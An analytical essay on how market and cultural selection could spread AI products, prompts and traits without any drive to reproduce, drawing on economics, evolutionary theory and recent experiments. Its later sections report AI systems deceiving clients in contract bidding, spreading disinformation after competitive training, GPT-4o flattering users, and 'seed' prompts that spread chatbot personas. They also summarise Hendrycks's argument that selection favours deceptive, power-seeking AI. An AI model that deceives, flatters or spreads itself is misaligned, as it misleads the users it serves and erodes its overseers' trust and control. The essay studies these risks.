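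*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) makes this point about copies of a model's weights and adds that selection itself can lead to exact copying. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to favour variants that make fewer copying errors. In organisms, chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep the error rate above zero, but a language model's error rate can fall to zero. In Hintze's experiments with very small networks, twelve populations reached an error rate of zero and stopped evolving. The variants that made exact copies took over because none of their copies carried a lethal mutation.

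Hintze also found that exact copies of a capable model take little computation to make, but inexact copies that keep most of its knowledge take a great deal. He estimated that making 100 copies of one small language model, each retaining about two thirds of its knowledge, would take four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. It is therefore impractical for now for large models to reproduce and mutate on their own as bacteria do, although he notes that cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms may change this.

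The protection covers only the copies of one model. If two companies each run a million copies of their own frozen model, p is one half and p(1 − p) is at its maximum. Buyers can then favour one model, and exact copying preserves whatever made it popular as it spreads. Developers add new variation by training new models and writing different wrappers around the same one.

### What the absence of a drive rules out

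Premise 2 is false. RNA, wheat and chain letters have no drive to reproduce, yet all can be selected for features that help them spread. This doesn't affect Boudry's claim, which is about where drives come from.

Being under selection is not enough to make something act selfishly. Some variants would also have to protect or promote themselves, their copies would have to inherit this behaviour, and it would have to lead to more copies than other behaviour does. Farmers have selected wheat for thousands of years, and it has never developed a defence against the harvest, because a plant that resisted harvesting would have left less seed for sowing. Similarly, translation software that interfered with being switched off would lose customers who noticed. If customers did not notice, or mistook the interference for reliability, selection could favour it.

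Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" has encouraged people to confuse selection with a desire to reproduce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called genes selfish because rival versions of a gene compete for the same place on a chromosome, and one can become more common only by displacing others. This kind of competition involves no motive. Godfrey-Smith likewise regards most talk of who "ultimately benefits" from an adaptation as metaphor.

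A feature also doesn't have to be good for anyone to spread. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle suppresses the normal one and multiplies inside the cell. Moulds that carry only the abnormal particle die, so selection among moulds works against the particle while selection inside them favours it, and the two limit each other. A product feature could likewise spread among competing products while harming their users, until customers leave or a regulator intervenes.

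A service without a drive to reproduce will not itself resist, as in the earlier example of the doubled electricity price. But it can still spread as far as others are willing to copy it, and selection will favour whatever makes them willing. Farmers replanted cereals whose grain stayed on the ear, and readers copied chain letters because they feared bad luck.

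## What a market selects: models, wrappers, products and firms

Customers who switch translation services cancel one product and subscribe to another without changing the weights or the prompt of either. Their decision still affects everything inside both products and the companies behind them. The claim that markets select among AI systems is too vague to test without specifying what varies, what people copy and what happens to the losers.

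### Four levels

| | Model | Wrapper | Product | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Weights, which depend on training data and method | Prompts, tools, memory, control code | The choice of model and wrapper, plus price, interface and contract | Ways of hiring, pricing, testing and doing research |
| What later versions inherit | The same weights, or a predecessor's data and training code | Text and code, including what rivals imitate | The design, the brand and the customer archive | Habits and methods that staff carry on |
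| What removes the losers | The developer withdraws the model | An engineer deletes it after a poor test | Customers cancel | Losses, bankruptcy or takeover |
| Rough length of a generation | Months | Hours to weeks | Months to years | Years to decades |

In Hull's terms, the product is an interactor, because buyers use it and pay for it as a whole. The weights, prompts and code are replicators, because people copy them when the product does well. A firm is an interactor too. Lenders and investors deal with it as a whole, and its success affects whether others adopt its methods.

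A replicator can spread because of what surrounds it. A mediocre model may reach millions of users inside an excellent product, just as a gene can become common by being near a useful one on the chromosome. If all the competitors rent the same model, customers choose only among wrappers, prices and brands. A firm can also keep selling a product that customers reject for years by covering its losses with profits from a very profitable one.

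The most important difference between selection among prompts and selection among firms is speed. An engineer can test two prompts, each on half the customers, and delete the worse one within a week, whereas a company with savings may take ten years to fail. In that time its engineers could run 500 such tests. Firms therefore do most of the selection among prompts themselves, using whatever measure their managers choose.

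### Selection without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian worked out how a market could select firms whose managers do not know why their firms succeed. He was responding to a dispute over whether businesspeople maximise profit. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the dispute to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businesspeople set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs rather than by the calculations in economics textbooks.

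Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the premise that nobody can follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. A bold plan may have a higher average return than a cautious one but also a greater chance of ruin, and the instruction does not settle which to choose. Afterward, however, it is clear which firms made money and which lost it. The profitable ones survive and the others disappear, whatever their managers intended.

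He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the travellers know. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded on that road start moving again, and the traffic pattern changes even though nobody has changed route.

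Alchian argued that a market can change in ways that surveys of businessmen miss. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labour. Similarly, replies that prolong conversations could become more common in support software even if every manager truthfully denied designing them to do so.

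A product can survive without being good if it is better than its actual competitors. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," Alchian wrote. If all the support products on sale prolong conversations, buyers can only choose the one that does it least. Trial and error doesn't guarantee that a company will find something better. Alchian compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a company that tests small wording changes each week may miss a better version that it could reach only by first making the product worse.

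Survival can also be due to luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen are still playing after a thousand years. A company's long life is therefore weak evidence that it does anything well. Survival by luck also does not lead to evolution under Lewontin's conditions, because nothing about the winners carries over to the next toss.

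A market can evolve only if traits are passed on, and Alchian proposed imitation as the main way this happens. Managers who don't know what works copy whatever successful firms have in common, such as customary markups or "proper" advertising. Alchian called imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Imitation can produce mutations too, since a firm that copies badly may hit on something better than the original. It also spreads features that contributed nothing, as when a company copies a rival's whole prompt, including the lines that had no effect on sales.

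Alchian's test is whether a firm makes a profit, not whether it spreads. A family company that pays out all its earnings can survive for a century without opening a second office. A market selects for spreading only to the extent that profitable firms expand or other firms copy them.

### What firms inherit

Imitation explains how one firm comes to resemble another, but a successful firm must also keep doing what made it successful. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter attribute this continuity to routines, which are regular ways of doing things, from setting prices to deciding which research to fund. They argue that routines persist because employees know them, often without a written version, and rely on one another to follow them. A firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory and extends them when it grows. If profits fall too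 low, it looks for better routines, including those of its competitors.

One routine at the support company might be to compare two prompt wordings every Friday and keep the one that leads to fewer cancellations. This routine produces new prompts every week. When two employees leave to found their own company, they can take the routine with them without copying any prompts, and within a year their software may have many of the same features. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) also compares routines to genes, but adds that routines operate within rules people deliberately designed.

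The economist Edith Penrose attacked such comparisons thirty years before Nelson and Winter, in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She thought it obscurantist to treat a firm's growth as the unfolding of a genetic nature, and she objected that calling innovations chance mutations leaves them unexplained. Her main argument, as Levallois describes it in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, is that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because people run them deliberately, usually to make a profit.

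She also worried, on political grounds, that biological language makes the growth of firms seem natural, even inevitable, and so draws attention away from ethics and public policy. Levallois thinks later readers have ignored this concern. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to the breeding of a splendid rose by sacrificing the early buds around it. Her warning also applies to software that prolongs conversations, because commercial success would not make it good or inevitable.

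Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. He had added the comparison because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help. Levallois traces the theory to statistics, which Alchian had learned partly from the work of the biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher. On this reading, the theory describes how the make-up of a population changes as some members prosper and others drop out, and this change can be calculated without knowing their motives.

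Both sides have a point. Purpose explains much about which products companies bring to market, but customers can still keep some and drop others for reasons nobody planned.

Penrose's doubt about heredity is harder to dismiss, because firms seldom have offspring and nothing in them works quite like a gene. Hodgson (2002), in *Darwinism in economics*, answers, as Lewontin did, that inheritance does not require genes, and adds that Darwin's own theory contained none. He accepts that the details are very different in biology and in economics. Late in life, Penrose told him that she had revised her opinion. Nelson, however, has advised economists to begin with the processes they observe, not with a theory from biology. This is easy enough with AI products. People copy files, rent models, imitate prompts and change jobs, and each of these makes later products resemble earlier ones.

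### Two wrappers around one model

Suppose that two companies sell support software built on the same frozen model. Their wrappers, Quiet and Nudge, differ only in that Nudge sends its customers reminders to use it. Quiet keeps 90% of its customers each month and Nudge keeps 95%. New customers choose between them in proportion to the customers each has kept, perhaps because they ask other shops what they use. If Nudge's share of the market is p, its share a month later is

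p′ = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.90(1 − p))

The ratio of Nudge's customers to Quiet's therefore grows each month by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. If Nudge starts with 1% of the market, the ratio is 1 to 99, and the two wrappers draw level after

ln 99 / ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 85 months

After another 85 months, Nudge has 99% of the market. The model itself has not changed, so examining it alone would not reveal that nearly every shop now gets reminders.

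Seven years is a long time in software, but the shift would be faster if customers left sooner. With monthly retention of 70% for Quiet and 90% for Nudge, Nudge would go from 1% to half of the market in about 18 months. The example also assumes that neither wrapper changes in the meantime, although Quiet's engineers could quickly add reminders and a regulator could ban reminders altogether.

### Selection and deliberate change in one equation

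The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the effect of selection from the effect of such changes. In words, the change in the average of some trait equals the part due to the greater success of variants that have more of it, plus the part due to changes in the variants themselves. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, in this case the number of reminders a week, and w is a variant's success, the fraction of customers it keeps. A bar marks an average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success and the trait, which is positive if more successful variants tend to have more of the trait. Δz is the change in the trait within a variant, and E is the average over the starting population.

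Suppose Quiet and Nudge each have half the customers, and Quiet sends no reminders while Nudge sends 10 a week, so the average customer gets 5. Average retention is 0.925, and the covariance between retention and reminders is 0.125. If neither company changes its wrapper, the second term is zero, and after one month selection raises the average by 0.125/0.925, or about 0.14, to 5.14 reminders a week.

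Suppose Nudge's maker responds to complaints by cutting its reminders from 10 a week to 9.6, and retention that month stays the same. The second term becomes about −0.21, which more than cancels that month's selection effect, and the average falls to 4.93. But selection acts again the next month, so somebody has to keep making cuts to stop the average from rising, even if fewer reminders mean fewer customers.

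Alchian's impersonal market belongs in the first term and Penrose's purposeful managers in the second, but imitation complicates this division. If Quiet's maker copies the reminders in full, the average jumps from 5 to 10 in a month. When we count by firm, selection accounts for only 0.14 of that increase, and change within a firm accounts for the other 4.86. But when we count by routine, the practice of sending reminders has been copied by a second company because it seemed to work in the first. A large second term for firms can therefore hide rapid selection among the routines they copy.

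Harré applies the equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents. His version has one term for selection between firms, separate terms for selection among the people and among the AI agents inside them, and further terms for the links between the two groups. It can describe a firm that is gaining on its competitors while the AI agents that get the most work inside it harm its performance. But the equation only divides up a change that has already happened and cannot predict how large any of the terms will be.

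### How strong selection among firms is

Some economists use Alchian's argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, on the grounds that competition will remove firms that do not. That defence requires strong selection, but measurements of efficiency suggest that selection is often fairly weak.

Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that, within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. If selection for efficiency were strong, the less productive plants would have closed or caught up.

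*Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015), by Giovanni Dosi and colleagues, examines the growth of manufacturers in the United States and Europe. Industries became more productive mainly because existing firms improved, and much less because productive firms took market share from unproductive ones. Productivity accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how fast firms grew, and most of that fifth came from recent changes in a firm's own productivity rather than from its level relative to competitors.

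The result was very different in retail. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) studied American retailing in the 1990s and found that nearly all productivity growth came from new stores replacing less productive ones. Many of the new stores belonged to national chains, while the stores that closed were often single shops. A chain opens a store by copying its routines into another building, so here successful routines did spread through expansion.

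Efficiency may also be the wrong trait to measure. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete, for which they could separate physical output from price. They found that differences in demand mattered more for a plant's survival than differences in physical efficiency. A wasteful plant can survive if it has loyal customers. That fits Alchian's test, which is profit, and it suggests that competition may not favour the AI products that do the most work with the fewest resources. Reminders raise demand directly, so selection could favour them more strongly than it favours an efficient translator.

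None of these studies measured AI wrappers, and software differs from concrete in ways that could strengthen or weaken selection. A shop can cancel a subscription at the end of the month, but its archive and its staff's habits may keep it from switching. Copying a competitor's prompt also costs far less than copying its factory. The weak selection among manufacturers does not imply a limit on how fast a wrapper's features can spread, because imitation appears in these figures as improvement within firms.

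### People, firms and AI as one unit

So far the firm has been something that grows or fails but seldom has offspring. In a 2025 opinion article, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that AI could alter the unit of selection, and asked whether humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they point to, including people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions, and AI's influence on their choice of partners and careers.

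Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality. Things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. The cells of plants and animals, for example, descend from a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, applies the idea to companies. He writes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. That could change if a portable AI system contained all of a company's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision structures. The company's owners could copy the system into a new setting and recruit new people around it, producing a descendant that resembles its parent. Competition might then favour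 the businesses that most reliably produce descendants. Rainey expects such businesses to choose and keep staff partly for their compliance with the AI's routines, and he warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondrion.

A fast-food chain already passes its know-how to new outlets through a manual and a training course. An AI system could carry much more of that know-how, including things nobody has written down, and the owners could install it in an afternoon. Such a business would be under selection for making more businesses like itself, even if every service inside it were task-bounded.

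The proposal has not been established, and Rainey calls his analysis speculative. He describes current language models as persisting and accumulating changes through retraining, but not reproducing independently. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, takes the idea seriously but writes that it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could come under such a dynamic. Even a successful transition might not produce a new mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats evolutionary and cognitive individuality as separate matters and asks what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to count as a cognitive individual.

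The hardest condition to meet is a shared fate. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that the parts in a biological transition lose the capacity to reproduce independently. A company's employees keep that capacity, since they have children whether or not the company opens a new branch. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a rule of inheritance that links human and AI reproduction, in which children receive devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Companies have no such rule. A rented model also serves their competitors, and former employees take routines elsewhere. The more easily wrappers and routines spread between firms, the less any one firm's success determines which of them multiply. A company that trained its own model on its own archive, and kept both secret, would come closer to being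 a single unit.

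## Evidence from simulated markets and from real AI products

The numbers in the Quiet and Nudge example were invented, but an experiment with nearly the same structure exists. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let different wrappers around one frozen model compete for money. It is the closest test of the objection from markets because the competitors are task-bounded services that each do one short job per round, keep no memory of it and stop.

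### Twenty prompts in a market

Each run had twenty AI agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In every round, each agent had to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

An agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market it was not fined for wrong answers, but it paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of one) it wrote. At first the average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units a round, which would bankrupt it in about five rounds.

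When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one. The program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude wrote a variation of that survivor's prompt for the new agent. Claude's instruction to vary the prompt did not mention money or success.

A neutral condition had no payments at all. In each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of others, also chosen at random. This showed how far rewriting alone would change the prompts, which is the second term of the Price equation. The team ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

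| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding prompts with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents from the largest family | 47% | 93% | 32% |

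Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though no rule discouraged it. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so prompts that told it to skip the working reduced token use but produced more errors. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so the relationship comes from the model and not from selection. By the last rounds, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while some in the accuracy market told the agent to double-check its calculations.

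The agents could not have planned any of this, because they did not know the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt, and they never learned whether an answer was right. The market changed which prompts were common, much as the petrol stations in Alchian's example determined which travellers kept going. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final prompts descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, although they replaced agents at about the same rate.

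In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or Claude may tend to write more careful prompts when asked to vary one. Rewriting may therefore explain some of the rise to 94% in the accuracy market. The token market is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there despite any such tendency. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the higher token use in the accuracy market, which did not differ clearly from the neutral result.

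The experiment is a very limited model of real markets. The experimenters built in the copying, so the results show what happens if people replace failed wrappers with copies of successful ones, but not how often people do so. The token market also paid full price for wrong answers, whereas a real shop would cancel support software that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in many domains nobody can check the work or bothers to. They also used only one model and one kind of task, and they tuned some settings in a pilot.

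The average agent in the token market also lost money, even in the last round, because an agent that writes 160 tokens for a payment of 100 loses 60 units. The population survived because each new agent started with 1,000 units. It stayed at twenty throughout, so the experiment could not have produced a Malthusian dynamic.

Still, it is a direct counterexample to premise 2, and it uses language models instead of RNA or wheat. Prompts with no drive to spread took over whole populations within 25 rounds, carrying a defect that no rule rewarded.

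### Users who copy their more successful peers

In that experiment a program decided what to copy, whereas in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated users decide. Each of 512 users chooses a model for their AI assistant (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, either "collective" or "selfish". The model writes a strategy to suit the attitude and turns it into code, which then plays against other users' assistants.

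The assistants play three games in which private and common interests conflict:

- In the public goods game, a player either keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and everyone in the group gets an equal share. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group pays to prevent a disaster, and each player would rather let others pay.
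- In the common resource game, players harvest something like a forest. It regrows fully if all show restraint, but one round of intensive harvesting by everyone destroys it for good.

After several games, each user compares earnings with a randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if the two earned the same and rises to only 73% at the largest possible gap in earnings. Occasionally a user switches at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and recorded where the populations settled. In the table, welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

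| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that small groups do better because some happen to consist entirely of collective assistants. Those groups can earn so much more than the rest that other users copy them. A group of 64 is very unlikely to consist entirely of collective assistants, and a selfish assistant can nearly always free-ride on the others.

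This is selection by imitation, and no assistant tries to spread. A "selfish" assistant tries to earn more for its user but does nothing to recruit new ones. In groups of 64, the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini still ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. The users did not want this result either, since most of them would have earned more if everybody had chosen differently.

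The researchers supplied the selfish attitude as an option, so the simulation shows that it wins but not that it would arise unprompted. The simulated users care only about earnings and can switch freely. Communication and reputation might make cooperation worthwhile, but the simulated assistants have neither. The exact results depend on how strongly earnings influence copying, although large groups remained riskier at the other strengths the team tried. Willis and colleagues present the results as indications of risk, not as forecasts.

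In the common resource game, large groups lost most of the wealth they could have had, even though the number of users never changed. Selection can therefore destroy a surplus through waste, without the population growth that Malthus described.

### Competition that changes a system from within

Two other experiments found that competition made AI systems less honest, but neither involved a population in which some variants displaced others.

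El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then trained the models on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

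With this variant, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of comparisons, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention that material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

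Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The paper's abstract gives relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen, which can make rare behaviour seem common. For sales and elections, it also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another.

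This is training rather than market selection, because the audience's choices changed the weights of a single model and no model lost its place to a competitor. The result supports Drexler's concession that competition for demand encourages appealing but harmful messages. The objection from markets also requires that sellers whose models produce such messages gain customers or imitators. A gain of a few percentage points in sales would give other sellers a good reason to imitate them.

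In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. The two bidders each had a private profile of their real abilities, costs and limits. A client model chose between them based on what they said, and an auditor model that could see the profiles counted the false claims. After one session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

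After a single revision, without any instruction about deception, GPT-5 went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, and Qwen3-Max from 8% to 44%. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained a deception rose from 64% to 78%. But the revision mostly made already dishonest bidders more successful, since all six models had told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of their sessions before any revision.

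The team also guided some bidders toward honesty as they revised. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract and deceived in only about 40% of its turns, but it still made more than five false claims per session. So we can't tell from the experiment how a truthful bidder would do.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rival strategy can displace once it is common. The experiment shows learning, but one revision by one agent cannot establish stability, which is a property of a population over many rounds. Unlike the arithmetic agents, the bidders had the goal of winning and could see why they had lost, so their deception is weak evidence about spread without a drive. It is more relevant to premise 3, since a company that gives its sales agent a memory and tells it to win more contracts creates roughly these conditions.

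### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI later published an unusually detailed account of the causes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

One cause was in training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company then tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version because of the users' response.

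OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could see that the behaviour was wrong, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Training on users' approval made OpenAI's model flattering, much as in El and Zou's experiment. A test of users' approval then helped it replace the previous version in a service with 500 million weekly users. Neither step required the model to have a drive to please people or to reach more of them. The replacement was a form of selection, but the company made the choice. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that flattery won customers from competitors or that competitors copied it.

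The episode can also be described more simply as a company relying on a poor measure of quality. Both descriptions can be true, because the company selected by that measure. The quick reversal shows that the process was easy to stop once people noticed it. However, this flattery was crude enough to notice within a weekend, and a milder version that users liked just as much might have lasted longer.

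### The model that users wanted back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted. One angry Reddit post received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12, all paying users had GPT-4o back.

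Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. In about 27% of them, users said they were attached to the model as a companion, and in about 13% they said they depended on it for work. Lai also found that users who felt the company had taken away their choice were more likely to protest in the language of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent other users.

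GPT-4o's return did not last, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. In November a member of its technical staff wrote publicly that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026), and it removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13. That percentage would be low regardless of the model's popularity if it included free users, who could not select it.

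Developers could still pay to use GPT-4o in their own products. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the end date for the oldest version available to them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*. Campaigners were by then asking the company to publish the model's weights. The remaining versions are due to close on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

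GPT-4o did nothing to organise the campaign to keep it in ChatGPT, but features that made people fond of it or dependent on it kept it there for another six months. The model persisted but did not spread, since its share of use shrank throughout that period.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but a trait that users liked in it reappeared in its successors. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a better personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. In evolutionary terms, people copied the trait because it had succeeded.

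Customers asked for a feature and got it. This ordinary business explanation accounts for everything in the case, including the users' motives, which they stated at length. The evolutionary description would add something if warmth kept increasing beyond what users or the company wanted, but the record so far does not show this. OpenAI also withdrew the model over the objections of its most devoted users. Their attachment delayed the decision, but the company still made it.

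### Personas that users pass on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes the case that looks most like biological spread. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found a recurring story. A user reports that ChatGPT has "awakened" as a conscious being, often one preoccupied with spirals. The user then posts manifestos on its behalf and shares "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some users also make "spores", files that describe a particular persona so it can continue in another conversation or on another company's model.

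Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge in early April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked.

A seed resembles a chain letter. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that this pattern of text is what replicates, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona might sincerely ask for peaceful coexistence, while the text behind it spreads because such pleas lead readers to share it. If so, a persona's apparent kindness is weak evidence that its spread is harmless.

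However, Lopez's evidence does not establish selection. Nobody has counted how many copies different seeds leave, so it is unclear whether some spread better than others. Lopez also reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find "their" insights elsewhere. One model talking to millions of people could produce the same persona many times without any copying between users. Similarly, the prompts in the neutral condition of the arithmetic experiment may have changed in a consistent direction merely because of Claude's writing habits. The personas also became less common after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, which suggests that they depended heavily on that model.

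One commenter on Lopez's post argued instead that many of the users probably believed they were helping a conscious being in distress, which would make their behavior misguided altruism rather than infection. The commenter compared this to describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers, which would leave out that Christians believe it. Another commenter replied that some claims spread well whether or not they are true. Both can be right, because believing a text can lead readers to copy it, as happened with chain letters.

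The case is also a poor test of whether AI systems can spread without a drive to do so. Lopez thinks it most likely that the personas' spread is mostly unplanned, but takes seriously the possibility that some pursue it deliberately. Many of these personas exist in long relationships with one user, supported by ChatGPT's memory of past chats, so they are not task-bounded services. If some do seek to spread, that is a problem for premise 1 as applied to companion chatbots, but it is not evidence about a translator that stops after each message.

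*Persona Parasitology* proposes a test for selection. If selection is strong, the personas should have split into distinct types by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting on Reddit. If they still look alike, that would be evidence against strong selection, although a small population may have gone through too few rounds of copying to diverge.

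## Whether selection by people amounts to domestication

In most of the cases so far, people decided what to copy. OpenAI's staff released the flattering version of GPT-4o and then withdrew it, and Reddit users chose to post the seeds. A defender of services can therefore give up premise 2 and argue that selection does act on AI products, but people do the selecting, as they do with dogs and wheat, so the products that spread will be the ones people want.

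On this view, AI is being domesticated, meaning that people control which variants reproduce. How reassuring this is depends on how secure their control is and what they select for.

### From competition to selfish AI

The defence began as a reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour AI over humans. Boudry and Friederich set out his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. On his account, Lewontin's conditions hold because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Competition then pushes companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI and to adopt the most effective agents available. Hendrycks expects that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

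Evolution sometimes produces altruism, chiefly toward relatives or partners who return favours. Hendrycks doubts that such circumstances will arise for AI systems that surpass people in every mental ability. He also notes that, over several decades, AI development has shifted from programs that engineers could understand to deep learning systems whose abilities they can hardly predict.

The step from "effective" to "selfish" needs the most support. A company wants an agent that wins customers, but not one that deceives the company or hoards its computing budget. The economist Tyler Cowen pressed this point in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built one.

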